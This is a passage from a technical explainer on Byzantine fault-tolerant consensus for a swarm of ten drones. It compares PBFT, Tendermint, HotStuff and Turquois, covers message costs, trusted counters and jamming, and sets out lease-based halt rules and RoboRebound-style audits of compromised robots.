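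The timers run out, and drone 2 becomes the leader of view 2. Drone 3 sends it the certificate for B. Drone 4 reports that it has no lock, and drone 1 falsely reports the same. Drone 2 voted for A in view 1 but never locked on it, so it can switch. It proposes B and attaches the certificate. Drones 2, 3 and 4 cast first votes for B, lock on it in view 2, cast second votes and fly to B, one view later than they would have if the leader in view 1 had not equivocated.

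Signatures may also expose drone 1. If the drones attach the leader's signed proposal to their votes, drone 2 receives two contradictory proposals that both carry drone 1's signature, and it can show them to anyone. Breaking a lock is harder to prove. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of Tendermint research, calls this "amnesia" and explains that the signed votes alone do not prove it. Investigators would have to collect the votes that correct members saw and check whether a newer certificate justified each change of vote.

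### Timeouts and the impossibility result

Step 6 needs a timer because, as Fischer and colleagues proved, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision without one if a member may crash. Their proof needs a starting state in which the outcome is still open. To show that one exists, we can line up eleven possible starts for the ten drones, from all preferring A to all preferring B, with one drone changing its preference at each step. The first start leads to A and the last to B. If every start had a fixed outcome, two neighbouring starts would lead to different sites even though only one drone's preference differs between them. But that drone may stop before it sends anything, and then the other nine cannot tell the two starts apart. They must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

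Fischer and colleagues concluded that every such protocol has a "window of vulnerability", during which a delay by a single member can keep all the others waiting. In the two-phase protocol, one such window occurs while members wait for the leader's proposal. Members have no clocks in their model, so they cannot time out. A timer lets the group leave a stuck view, but the group reaches a decision only if some later view lasts long enough for its messages to arrive. This is the assumption of partial synchrony. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out solutions in practice.

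A timeout that is too short makes drones abandon views that would have succeeded. Suppose jamming makes every message take three seconds. A view needs a proposal and two rounds of voting, one after another, so it takes at least nine seconds. If the timeout starts at two seconds and doubles after each failure, as in PBFT, the first three views fail after two, four and eight seconds, and the group loses 14 seconds. The fourth view lasts up to 16 seconds, which is enough if its leader is correct. Tendermint adds a fixed amount to the timeout after each failure instead of doubling it, so it recovers more slowly from an initial timeout that is much too short.

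A timeout that is too long delays the group when leaders crash. If it starts at one minute and doubles each time, three crashed leaders in a row keep the drones hovering for seven minutes. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi cite a test of Tendermint with 128 members spread around the world, in which crashing 42 of them cut throughput from 438 to 164 transactions per second. When a crashed member was due to lead, most of the delay came from timeouts.

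Neither mistake can send the drones to different sites, because the locks carry over from view to view no matter when the timers run out. Castro and Liskov contrast this with two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which relied on timing for safety. In those systems, an attacker could delay messages from correct members until the others took them for faulty and expelled them, which is usually easier than taking control of a member. The halt rule covers what agents should do if view after view fails.

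Compromised drones cannot stall the group by repeatedly demanding a new leader. In PBFT, a member whose own timer is still running joins a change of leader only when f + 1 others have asked for one, so at least one correct member must have asked. Jamming is a greater threat to progress because the order of leaders is usually fixed and public, so an attacker can jam each leader in turn. Some designs make leaders harder to target in advance by choosing them through a random draw that others can verify afterwards.

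### PBFT, Tendermint, HotStuff and HotStuff-2

The change of leader went smoothly because drone 2 heard about drone 3's lock. Suppose instead that drone 3's report is slow, and drone 2 proposes A after hearing only from drones 1 and 4. Drone 3 refuses, drones 2 and 4 vote for A, and drone 1 sends its vote for A only to drone 2, which then locks on A. In view 3, drone 3 leads and proposes B without receiving drone 2's report, and drone 2 now refuses. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) shows that this pattern can repeat forever, in which case the drones never decide, although safety still holds.

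PBFT prevents this by having the new leader collect reports from a quorum and send all of them to every member with its proposal. In the example, drone 2 would send the reports from itself and drones 1 and 4, none of which records a lock. If anyone had acted on B, at least two correct drones would have locked on B, and at least one of them would be among the three that reported. Drone 3 can check this itself, so it knows it can safely give up its lock. The group can move on as soon as the reports arrive, but the leader's messages are large because each one contains a quorum of reports.

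Castro and Liskov built a file system on PBFT and found it 3% slower than a standard one that kept no copies. They measured this in normal operation with a working leader, because their test software could not yet change leaders.

Tendermint, which calls its two votes prevote and precommit, avoids the large messages by waiting. Its members forward every vote they receive, so once the network has settled, a certificate that reaches one correct member soon reaches them all. The new leader then knows the newest certificate and proposes its value. Tendermint uses the same messages whether or not the previous leader failed, which Buchman and colleagues believe makes it easier to understand and implement correctly. After a failed view, however, the group must wait for the longest delay the designer allowed for, even if messages are arriving much faster.

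HotStuff removes the wait by adding a third voting phase. Agents lock only after a quorum has confirmed that it holds the first certificate. Before drone 3 could lock on B, at least two correct drones would have to hold B's certificate. A new leader that hears from three of the four drones, including itself, must hear from at least one of those two, so it cannot miss the certificate. The leader also collects the votes and sends out the certificates, which keeps the number of messages low. When a group makes a continuous stream of decisions, HotStuff can overlap the phases of successive decisions and hide most of the delay from the third phase, but a group making a single decision must wait for all three phases.

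Malkhi and Nayak (2023) returned to two phases with HotStuff-2 in *Extended Abstract*. The leader first checks whether it has a certificate from the view just before. If it does, no newer lock can exist, so the leader proposes the certified value immediately. If not, it waits to hear from all the correct members, as in Tendermint. The wait adds little delay by comparison, because a view that produced no certificate has usually run until its timeout anyway.

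| Protocol | Voting phases | How the group gets past old locks | Data sent to change leader grows with | Needs a fixed wait after a failed view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 2 | The leader sends everyone a quorum of reports | n² | No |
| Tendermint | 2 | The leader waits for the newest certificate | n | Yes |
| HotStuff | 3 | A quorum knows of a certificate before anyone locks | n | No |
| HotStuff-2 | 2 | The leader uses the previous view's certificate, or waits if it has none | n | Only if the leader lacks that certificate |

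The growth rates come from a 2023 post about HotStuff-2 on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts. Such figures depend on what the writer counts. The post gives n² as Tendermint's worst case for a whole decision, while Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi give n³. They assume that every vote goes to every member, while the post assumes a way of spreading votes that needs less communication.

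For the ten drones, two phases with a wait after failed views are probably the best choice. The group is small and has one decision to make, so a third phase would slow down every attempt and save time only after a failure. Shrestha, Kate and Nayak note in *Hydrangea* that tolerating the largest possible number of compromised members takes at least three message steps (a proposal and two rounds of votes) even when all goes well, so protocols that can decide in two steps tolerate fewer.

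### Database two-phase commit is something else

The two-phase commit protocol used in databases has a similar name and structure, but it does not protect against a lying member. In this protocol, which Gray and Lamport (2004) describe in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, a coordinator asks every participant to prepare a change, such as one part of a bank transfer. If all of them reply that they are prepared, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort.

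The participants don't check the coordinator's instructions with each other, so a compromised coordinator can tell half of them to commit and the other half to abort, and they will obey. Even an honest coordinator can block the group by crashing after everyone has prepared, because the participants then cannot know what it decided. Gray and Lamport prevent this blocking by using several coordinators, which can continue as long as a majority of them are working. But Gray and Lamport still assume that a failed machine stops and never does anything wrong.

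Two-phase commit also differs from Byzantine voting in giving every participant a veto, which makes sense if the change requires all of them to do their part. A Byzantine vote has to be able to succeed without f of the members, since those may be the compromised ones. A design that specifies "two-phase commit among the agents" is therefore not Byzantine fault-tolerant, and one silent drone out of ten could stop the group from ever committing.

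### Counting the messages

If every agent sends its votes to every other agent over a separate link, the leader sends n − 1 proposals and each of the two phases takes n(n − 1) votes, for a total of (n − 1)(2n + 1) messages. PBFT sends n − 1 fewer because it treats the proposal as the leader's first vote.

If the leader collects the votes instead, it sends every other agent three messages (the proposal, the first certificate and the final result) and receives two votes from each, for a total of 5(n − 1) messages. HotStuff's extra phase raises this to 7(n − 1).

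On a shared radio channel, one transmission can reach everyone. In *Wireless Streamlet*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count n + 1 transmissions for a proposal and one round of votes. A second round adds n more, for a total of 2n + 1.

| Method | 4 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents | Message steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes to everyone, separate links | 27 | 779 | 19,899 | 3 |
| Leader collects votes, two phases | 15 | 95 | 495 | 5 |
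| Leader collects votes, three phases (HotStuff) | 21 | 133 | 693 | 7 |
| Everyone votes to everyone, shared radio channel | 9 | 41 | 201 | 3 |

With four agents, the differences hardly matter, and voting to everyone is the fastest. With a hundred agents on separate links, letting the leader collect the votes cuts the number of messages by a factor of 40. It cuts the data by much less if each certificate is a list of signatures. Each list contains 67 signatures, and the leader sends two certificates to each of the other 99 agents, so the total is about 13,600 signatures, compared with 19,899 for voting to everyone. HotStuff avoids sending these lists by using threshold signatures, which combine the votes into a single short signature. But a threshold signature doesn't show who voted, so the group is less able to identify a member that equivocated.

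The low counts also assume a correct leader. If 33 of the 100 agents are compromised and lead the first 33 views, the group may need 34 views and up to about 17,000 messages. No deterministic protocol can avoid this kind of growth entirely. Lewis-Pye (2026), in *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication*, discusses a bound from the 1980s showing that the number of messages needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to f² + n. He shows that this many messages are needed to spread the result to every correct member, and that the group can settle the result with far fewer.

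On a shared radio channel, having the leader collect the votes does not reduce the number of transmissions. The leader transmits three times and each other agent twice, for the same total of 2n + 1, and the decision takes five steps instead of three. Drones within radio range of each other should therefore normally broadcast their votes. Broadcasting also makes equivocation harder, because the other drones can usually hear both conflicting messages, although Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker with a directional antenna could still reach only some of them.

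*Asynchronous BFT Consensus Made Wireless* (2025) explains that agents sharing a channel may have to compete for it each time they send a message, so protocols with many messages cause congestion. Wang and colleagues give each agent a fixed time slot for its vote and favour leaders whose radio signals the others receive well. In their experiments, this approach had higher throughput and steadier delays than PBFT and HotStuff when many packets were lost.

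Lost packets are a particular problem for small groups. In the first run with four drones, one was silent, so the other three needed every message from each other: two deliveries of the proposal, six of first votes and six of second votes. If each delivery succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 14 succeed only 49% of the time. Sending each message twice raises the chance to about 97%. The timeout should allow time for those repeats, or the drones will keep replacing leaders that are not faulty.

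## Choosing hardware and network assumptions

The ten drones need a quorum of seven because up to three of them may lie and any message may be late. A designer who can rule out lying, lateness or equivocation needs fewer drones for the same f:

| Assumption | Agents needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | What can go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may crash but never lie; messages may be late | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | One lying agent can split the group |
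| At most f agents lie; messages may be late | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | f + 1 lying agents can split the group |
| At most f agents lie; signed messages always arrive on time | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Jamming and one lying agent can split the group |
| At most f agents lie; messages may be late; a trusted counter in every agent prevents equivocation | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | One agent with a broken counter can split the group |

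Three of the four options need the same number of agents, so the choice among those three depends on which assumption would be hardest for an attacker to break.

### Crash faults only, and the example of SwarmRaft

If agents never lie, a simple majority is a large enough quorum, because any two majorities share at least one agent, and that agent will not vote for both sites. Dwork and colleagues proved that 2f agents are too few to tolerate f crashes when messages may be late. Each half of the group would have to be able to decide alone in case the other half had crashed, so two working halves that lost contact could choose different sites.

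But a single liar can then complete a majority on both sides, as in the earlier example with nine drones.

Dev, Madhwal and colleagues (2025) built the drone positioning system *SwarmRaft* on Raft, a leader-based protocol that handles crashes. They argue that crashes are the typical fault in swarms, so Byzantine protocols add needless complexity. Each drone sends a leader its satellite position and its measured distances to the other drones. The leader checks whether the positions fit the distances, recalculates any that don't, and sends the results to everyone.

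Raft lets the swarm replace a leader that crashes, but it doesn't protect against a compromised leader, which could send false positions, and different ones to different drones. Dev and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every drone's computer and radio can be trusted and that only satellite receivers can be corrupted. In their condition n ≥ 2f + 1, f therefore counts corrupted receivers. They also write that the system tolerates f "Byzantine faults", including collusion, which readers could easily take to mean compromised drones. With 17 drones, the system is meant to cope with eight false satellite positions. Its consensus layer tolerates no compromised drones, whereas a Byzantine vote among 17 drones would tolerate five.

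In simulations with the smallest permitted swarm for each number of spoofed drones, the average position error fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarm grew. These simulations tested the sensor check and assumed that every drone could reach every other on time. That assumption is optimistic for a system meant to work under jamming, because an attacker who jams the satellite signal may also jam the drones' radios.

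The sensor check could also run on top of a Byzantine protocol. If the leader attached the signed reports to its results, every drone could repeat the calculation before voting to accept the results.

### Guaranteed timing

When every message arrives on time, a drone that hasn't heard from another by the deadline knows that the other is faulty. Signatures also stop a faulty commander from dividing the group by sending different orders to different agents. The commander signs its order, and the agents pass it on for f + 1 rounds, each adding its own signature. An agent accepts an order only if it carries at least as many signatures as there have been rounds. An order that first appears in the last round therefore carries f + 1 signatures. Since at most f agents are faulty, at least one signature is from a correct agent, which has already sent the order to everyone else. All correct agents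 therefore end up with the same set of orders. If the set contains two, they know that the commander lied, and they all fall back on the same default.

This works for a single commander's order with any number of compromised agents. If the agents instead share their own preferences this way and follow the majority, the correct agents have to outnumber the compromised ones, which is why the table gives 2f + 1. Otherwise nobody could tell which half of the group was honest.

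When a jammer can block messages, a missed deadline no longer shows that a drone is faulty. Nine drones using this method should tolerate four compromised members. Suppose only one is compromised, and a jammer separates the other eight into two groups of four. The first group prefers site A and the second prefers site B. The compromised drone can reach both groups, and it sends the first a signed vote for A and the second a signed vote for B. Each group now has five votes for its own site and has heard nothing from the other four drones. The rules treat those four as faulty, so each group goes ahead, and correct drones enter both sites.

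Under a protocol for partial synchrony, nine drones need six votes. Each group has only five, so both keep hovering. The drones can tolerate only two compromised members instead of four, but jamming can no longer violate safety. The lower tolerance is worth accepting when radio is contested, because jamming a channel is usually much easier than taking over a drone.

Longer jamming doesn't weaken the guarantee. After the network recovers, the protocol by Dwork and colleagues for signed messages finishes within 4(n + 1) rounds, or 44 rounds for ten drones. They also describe how a member that missed the vote can accept a decision once f + 1 different members report it, because at least one of them is correct. Members that have decided should keep repeating the result, since a jammer may block any single announcement.

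Guaranteed timing is a more reasonable assumption for processors wired together inside one vehicle, because an attacker would have to reach the cables. For a radio link that is usually good, the protocol by Momose and Ren described earlier may be a reasonable compromise.

### Why signatures alone do not help

Signatures lower the number of agents needed when timing is guaranteed, but Dwork and colleagues proved that they don't when messages can be late. Suppose a system of nine drones, one fewer than the bound requires, is meant to tolerate three compromised members. The drones are in north, middle and south groups of three. The north group prefers A, the south group prefers B, and messages between north and south are very late. The middle group is compromised and tells the north that it supports A and the south that it supports B. As in the earlier example with four compromised drones, each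 outer group has to decide without the other because the other may have crashed, so the north chooses A and the south chooses B.

Signatures prevent the middle group from forging messages, but it only needs to sign contradictory statements with its own keys. The north and south could expose it by comparing those statements, but the messages they would need to compare arrive too late.

The proof holds even if all the members have perfectly synchronised clocks, so accurate satellite time doesn't reduce the number of drones needed either, as long as their messages can be late.

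### Trusted counters

The middle group in this proof succeeds by sending conflicting messages to different agents. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Veronese, Correia and colleagues) describes MinBFT, a protocol that prevents this with a small piece of trusted hardware. Each agent contains a tamperproof component that holds a counter and a secret key. To send a message, the agent passes it to the component, which raises the counter by one and signs the message together with the new number. Even if an attacker controls the rest of the agent, the component never gives two messages the same number.

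The receivers must also process each sender's messages in order, without gaps. Suppose a compromised leader among seven drones proposes A to three of them and B to the other three. The leader's component numbers the proposals 41 and 42. A drone that receives number 42 first sees that 41 is missing and waits for it. Drones that received number 41 include it in their own confirmations, so the others soon get it too. Every correct drone then either handles the proposal for A first or stops processing the leader's messages because number 41 is missing.

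An agent accepts a proposal after f + 1 agents have confirmed it. In a group of 2f + 1, two sets of f + 1 may share only one agent, and that agent may be compromised. This matters most when the leader changes, because the shared agent might conceal that it confirmed the old leader's proposal. MinBFT therefore makes each agent report every message it has sent since the last saved checkpoint. A concealed message leaves a gap in the message numbers, so the other agents reject the report.

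MinBFT, by Veronese and colleagues, needs no timing assumption for safety, so it remains safe under jamming. It also takes one fewer round of messages than PBFT. In *Byzantine Agreement Service for Cooperative Wireless Embedded Systems*, Xu, Wegner and colleagues measured the effect of a similar counter on four Raspberry Pi computers connected by Wi-Fi. The counter cut the delay from 113 to 60 milliseconds when one machine proposed a value for the others to accept, and from 786 to 119 milliseconds when the machines combined signed temperature readings. They simulated the trusted component in ordinary software and did not test jamming or attacks on the machines, so these figures concern only speed.

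A counter also doesn't prevent an agent from sending the same false value to everyone. Xu and colleagues give the example of three thermometers where the temperature is about 5 °C. One reports 5.1 °C, a faulty one reports −30 °C, and the third is too slow to take part. The group cannot tell which reading is right unless it has other information, such as the largest error a working sensor can make. With 3f + 1 agents, the median of the readings that arrive is always reasonable. A group that uses counters to reduce the number of agents may therefore need some other check on its measurements.

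### Missing, broken and captured counters

Fitting counters to only some of the agents often gains nothing. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* proves that, under partial synchrony, tolerating f faulty agents requires either 3f + 1 agents in total or at least 2f + 1 agents with trusted hardware. Ten drones can tolerate three compromised members without counters. Tolerating four requires counters in at least nine of the ten, so fitting only eight would not raise the limit. A counter in the leader alone can still be useful, because it prevents contradictory proposals and can speed up the protocol.

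The number of working counters can also fall over time. The same paper points out that hardware becomes obsolete and that manufacturers may have to revoke trust in it after finding a flaw. Suppose all ten drones have counters and use a quorum of six to tolerate four compromised members. If an attacker breaks the counters in two drones, the group is back to the plain majority vote that sent drones to both sites. Once a flaw is known, the designer has to raise the quorum and replace the hardware.

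Counters in ordinary memory are fast, but even an undamaged one returns to zero after a restart. If such a counter kept its old key, an attacker could restart it and use it to sign a second message with a number it had already used. The design in *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* creates a new counter with a new key for each view, so after a restart the group only has to change its leader.

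Physical capture is a greater danger for drones than for servers in a locked room. Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted component adds a point of failure when an attacker has physical access, because protecting hardware from such attacks is "at best complicated". An attacker who recovers a crashed drone could have days to open the chip and extract its key. In a group of exactly 2f + 1, one captured drone may be enough to make the others reach conflicting decisions. A group of 3f + 1 without trusted counters can tolerate the captured drone as one of its f compromised members.

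The damage from opening one chip also depends on the kind of key it holds. Veronese and colleagues describe two versions of their component. In the faster one, the components share secret keys to check each other's messages, so anyone who opens one chip can forge messages from every drone. In the slower one, each component signs with its own private key and the others check its signatures with a public key, so opening one chip exposes only one drone. Much of the speed that Xu and colleagues gained with signed readings came from replacing signatures with shared keys, which would be a poor choice for drones that an attacker may capture.

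For drones over hostile ground, it is safer to keep 3f + 1 agents and the usual quorum, and to treat counters as extra protection. Counters still make equivocation harder, and if one fails, the group is no less safe than it would be without counters. Trusted hardware can also force an agent to halt when its authorisation expires, and this works with the full 3f + 1 agents.

### When not everyone hears everyone

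So far we have assumed that every drone can send messages directly to every other. In a radio mesh, drones relay messages between those out of range of each other, and a compromised drone can change or drop the messages it is supposed to relay.

Two paths are independent if they share no drone between the sender and the receiver. Without signatures, two correct drones that are out of each other's range need more than 2f independent paths between them. At most f of these paths contain a compromised drone, so at least f + 1 copies of a message arrive unchanged, and the receiver can accept any version that arrives by f + 1 paths. With only 2f paths, f could carry the true message and f a false one, and the receiver could not tell which was true.

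Signatures reduce the number of independent paths a message needs. A compromised drone cannot alter a signed message without detection, so the receiver needs only one honest path, which f + 1 independent paths guarantee. For ten drones with f = 3, that means four paths instead of seven. Independent paths start at different neighbours, so a drone at the edge of the group needs at least four others within range, or seven without signatures. Ten drones in a line along a valley have far too few neighbours each, and one compromised drone in the middle could cut off one part of the line from the other.

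These conditions must hold while the drones move and the jammer is active. If they fail temporarily, a protocol for partial synchrony treats the missing messages as late and waits. Robots that need only approximate agreement can use filters that discard extreme values from their neighbours, but these filters have their own connectivity conditions.

### Turquois and the limit on lost messages

Protocols for partial synchrony assume that the network will become reliable for a while, but radio networks may always lose some messages. Moniz (2010), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Agreement Protocols for Wireless Ad hoc Networks*, discusses a proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement among n nodes if more than n − 2 deliveries may be lost in each step, even when timing is guaranteed. For ten drones, the limit is eight lost deliveries per step, and a single silent drone accounts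 for nine because none of the other drones receives its message.

*Turquois*, by Moniz, Neves and Correia, avoids this result by using random choices. It has no leader and chooses between two options, which suits the mine. Each agent regularly broadcasts its current preference and goes through three phases, moving to the next whenever it has messages from more than (n + f)/2 agents. With ten drones and f = 3, it needs messages from seven, the same as the usual quorum.

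1. The agent adopts the option that most of these messages support.
2. If more than (n + f)/2 agents support the same option, it keeps that option. Otherwise, it declares no preference.
3. If more than (n + f)/2 agents still support one option, it decides on it. If it has at least one valid message for an option, it adopts that option for the next attempt. If all the messages declare no preference, it flips a coin.

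The coin flips ensure that enough correct agents eventually start with the same preference. Agents also reject any message that doesn't follow from the messages of earlier phases, which limits how a compromised agent can lie.

No amount of message loss can make two correct agents decide differently. Progress is certain only in rounds where the number of lost deliveries between correct agents, σ, satisfies:

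σ ≤ ⌈(n − t)/2⌉ · (n − k − t) + k − 2

Here t is the number of agents that are actually compromised, which may be smaller than f, and k is the number of agents that must decide. The designer chooses k above (n + f)/2 and no higher than n − f. For ten drones with f = 3, the only possible value is k = 7. If no drone is compromised, the limit is 5 × 3 + 5 = 20 lost deliveries per round. It falls quickly as t rises:

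| Compromised drones (t) | Deliveries between correct drones per round | Losses that still guarantee progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 20 |
| 1 | 72 | 15 |
| 2 | 56 | 9 |
| 3 | 42 | 5 |

With three compromised drones, losing more than about 12% of the remaining deliveries could stall the group. In practice, the group may well tolerate more, because the formula covers the worst pattern of losses and most patterns do less harm. In *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Wireless Ad hoc Networks*, Moniz, Neves and Correia simulated 100 agents with k = 67 and no compromised members. The formula gives a limit of 1,715 failed deliveries for that group, but the agents still reached a decision when at least 2,500 failed in each round.

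Moniz and colleagues also tested the protocol on up to 16 computers with Wi-Fi. The table shows average decision times in milliseconds. The first number in each pair is the time when all agents started with the same preference, and the second is the time when they were split between the two options.

| Agents | No faults | f agents crashed | f agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 / 29 | 42 / 44 | 45 / 80 |
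| 10 | 43 / 72 | 168 / 189 | 145 / 289 |
| 16 | 88 / 236 | 396 / 423 | 591 / 904 |

Crashes slow the group down even though fewer agents compete for the channel, because each remaining agent needs every message from the others. In the hardest case, with 16 agents, five of them compromised and preferences split, Turquois took 0.9 seconds, while two older leaderless protocols took about 6 and 20 seconds.

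How often the agents broadcast makes a large difference. In the later simulations, the best interval in milliseconds was roughly equal to the number of agents. Shorter intervals flooded the channel. With 100 agents and an interval below 31 milliseconds, the group failed to decide within 1,000 rounds.

The computers in the Wi-Fi tests were at most a few metres apart, and nobody jammed them. Moniz and colleagues left leader-based protocols out of the comparison because a jammer could keep targeting the leader, though they acknowledged that some of these protocols are faster. The ten drones would therefore probably decide faster with a leader while the radio is mostly clear. Turquois makes more sense if the designer expects a jammer that can pick out individual drones but cannot silence most of the group.

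## Setting the halt rule and restarting

Suppose drone 3 is flying along the tunnel behind site A when a jammer splits the group in half, leaving drone 3 in contact with only four others. Neither half can collect the seven votes needed for a decision. But drone 3 is still moving at 15 metres per second, and the voting rules don't cover what it should do next.

The designer has to treat the group's halt and each agent's own response as separate events. The group stops deciding when fewer than q agents respond. Each agent must then deal with its unfinished task alone, since it may be unable to hear any of the others. But if only drone 3 loses contact with everyone, the other nine can go on deciding, and only drone 3 has to stop. For missions where stopping is the right response, the designer gives each drone a safe halt, a preset low-risk state that it enters by itself.

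### Why a stop order is not enough

Agents that carry on until someone orders them to stop may not halt when communication is lost, because jamming that blocks votes also blocks the order. Asking for an acknowledgement doesn't help, because if none arrives, the sender cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for status messages between software agents, points out that the group cannot count on a faulty agent to report its own trouble.

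A receiver may acknowledge an order that doesn't reach the programs meant to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a file store or a database. Two receivers each passed notices withdrawing permissions to four of the gateways. They then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways kept the old permission, and 112 of 225 forbidden calls took effect. This share follows from how the calls were divided among the gateways, so it doesn't indicate how common such failures are. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can get information to a gateway while it is unreachable.

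The remedy is to make halting the default. An agent may act only while it holds a lease, which is an authorisation that expires at a set time unless the group renews it. An agent that loses contact with the group therefore halts when its lease expires, without needing a stop order. A jammer that blocks renewals can make a drone halt early but cannot extend its lease.

Leases add an assumption about time that the voting protocol doesn't need. *Bodega* (2025), which uses leases to speed up reads from a replicated database, explains that the clocks only have to run at nearly the same speed for the length of the lease, even if they show different times. This is much easier to guarantee than prompt message delivery, because a jammer can't affect the speed of a drone's clock.

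### The halt rule, step by step

The ten drones could use the following rule, with a five-second lease:

1. Every two seconds, each active drone broadcasts a signed request to renew its lease. The request names its task and includes the current reading of its own timer.
2. A drone that agrees signs a vote that repeats the request. It also notes on its own clock when it voted.
3. With seven matching votes, including its own, the requesting drone has a lease. The five seconds run from the timer reading in the request.
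4. The drone ends the lease slightly early to allow for an inaccurate clock. If its clock could be off by 0.05 seconds over five seconds, it stops acting after 4.95 seconds.
5. If the lease runs out, the drone brakes to a hover, which takes three seconds.
6. It hovers where it stopped and keeps avoiding collisions, which needs no vote. At a preset battery level, it lands.

The lease in step 3 runs from the request because votes can arrive late. If it ran from the votes' arrival, a jammer could delay them for a minute, and the drone would then act on an authorisation that the group had already given to another drone. Votes can only be cast after the request is made, so a lease that runs from the request always ends no later than five seconds after the votes are cast.

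In the worst case, the drone flies at full speed for those five seconds and covers 15 × 5 = 75 metres. If it then slows down at a constant rate over three seconds, it averages 7.5 metres per second and covers another 7.5 × 3 = 22.5 metres. The drone may therefore travel up to 97.5 metres after the last valid votes. If the tunnel is 60 metres long, this rule would not stop it before the far wall. Flying at 5 metres per second with the same brakes would cut the distance to 27.5 metres.

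A shorter lease also cuts the distance, but it makes the drone halt more often for no good reason. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* treats an agent as unreachable after 2.5 times its reporting interval, which allows for one lost message and some delay. A five-second lease with requests every two seconds has the same ratio. The table assumes that each request fails one time in ten, independently of the others:

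| Lease | Failed requests in a row before a halt | Distance after the last valid votes | Needless halts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 | 67.5 m | about 160 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 97.5 m | about 16 |
| 7 seconds | 3 | 127.5 m | about 1.6 |
| 9 seconds | 4 | 157.5 m | about 0.16 |

Each extra two seconds of lease adds 30 metres and makes needless halts ten times rarer. Failures on a real radio link tend to come in bursts, so longer leases would prevent fewer needless halts than these figures suggest.

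Some actions cannot be interrupted once they start. For example, a drone should release a payload only if enough of its lease remains for the payload to reach the ground.

### Handing over a task

Suppose the tunnel has room for only one drone, and drone 8 must replace drone 3, which has gone silent. If drone 8 sets off at once, it may meet drone 3, which could still be flying on a valid lease. The group has to wait until that lease has expired and drone 3 has had time to stop.

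The voters can enforce this wait without hearing from drone 3. After voting for a lease, a drone refuses to vote for another drone's lease on the same task for just over eight seconds, which covers the lease, the braking time and a margin for clock error. Drone 8 needs seven votes, and at least four of them must come from drones that voted for drone 3's last lease. At most three of those four are compromised, so at least one is correct and will refuse until the wait is over.

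*LeaseGuard* (2025), which adds leases to the crash-tolerant protocol Raft, also allows for clock error on both sides. The holder stops early by the largest error its clock can build up during the lease, and its successor waits that much longer. An attacker who can slow the holder's clock could still prolong a lease. *T-Lease* (2021) therefore describes a lease meant to withstand an attacker. While the holder's lease is unexpired, the granting agent's record must name that holder.

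A compromised drone can also ignore its lease. To prevent this, the designer has to put the lease check in a part of the drone that the attacker doesn't control.

### RoboRebound

Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RoboRebound*, built such a check for groups of robots. They surveyed 34 protocols for coordinating robots and found that all let a compromised robot mislead the others with false reports. A Byzantine vote on every movement would not solve this. If the voting computers are all on one robot, an attacker who captures it controls them all, and if they are on different robots, the radio is too slow and unreliable for steering. A compromised robot can also do damage by driving into things.

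They therefore settled for a weaker goal, which they call bounded-time interaction. A compromised robot may misbehave briefly, but it must be disabled within a fixed time.

Each robot gets two small trusted processors. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. They keep a running cryptographic hash of everything that passes through them, so the main computer cannot later misreport what it sensed, sent or did. An attacker can reprogram the main computer but not these two processors.

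Robots regularly audit each other:

1. The robot asks several neighbours for an audit. Its trusted motor processor stamps each request with the time on its own clock.
2. The robot sends each auditor a log of its recent inputs and outputs, together with a saved copy of its state from when the log began.
3. The auditor checks the log against the fingerprints. It then feeds the logged inputs into its own copy of the control program and compares the results with what the robot actually did.
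4. If everything matches, the auditor sends back a token that carries the time stamp from the request.
5. The trusted motor processor needs valid tokens from f + 1 different robots. If it has too few, it stops passing on commands to the motors and messages to the radio, and puts the robot into its safe mode.

If a robot fails its audits, refuses them or drives out of range, its tokens expire and the trusted processor shuts it down without needing a stop order. Up to f compromised robots may issue each other tokens, but each still needs one more from a correct robot, which will not issue one after finding misbehaviour. A robot therefore enters safe mode within one token lifetime of first misbehaving. Tokens carry the audited robot's own time, so the robots don't need synchronised clocks.

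Gandhi and colleagues tested the trusted processors on a wheeled robot and simulated larger groups. In the main attack, 25 simulated robots headed for a common destination in a 150-second run, and after 15 seconds one of them began sending false position reports in the others' names. Without RoboRebound, the correct robots treated their way as blocked and never reached the destination. With it, the compromised robot briefly disturbed the group, failed its audits and shut down, and the others ended up roughly where they would have without an attack. Gandhi and colleagues write that it was disabled "quickly" but don't give a time. The guaranteed limit on that time is the token lifetime, which has to be longer than the four seconds between audits. No correct robot entered safe mode in any of their simulations.

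The added hardware was inexpensive and the extra load was small. The two processors cost about €3 each and ran 106 and 145 lines of code. In the worst case, auditing used about 6% of the sensor processor's capacity and 17% of the motor processor's. Each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes per second. With f = 3, the robot sends this log to four auditors, which takes about 26 kilobits per second before overheads. This is far more than the robots' ordinary position reports use, but a small load for a Wi-Fi link. In simulations with up to 324 robots, the load per robot levelled off because each robot dealt only with its neighbours.

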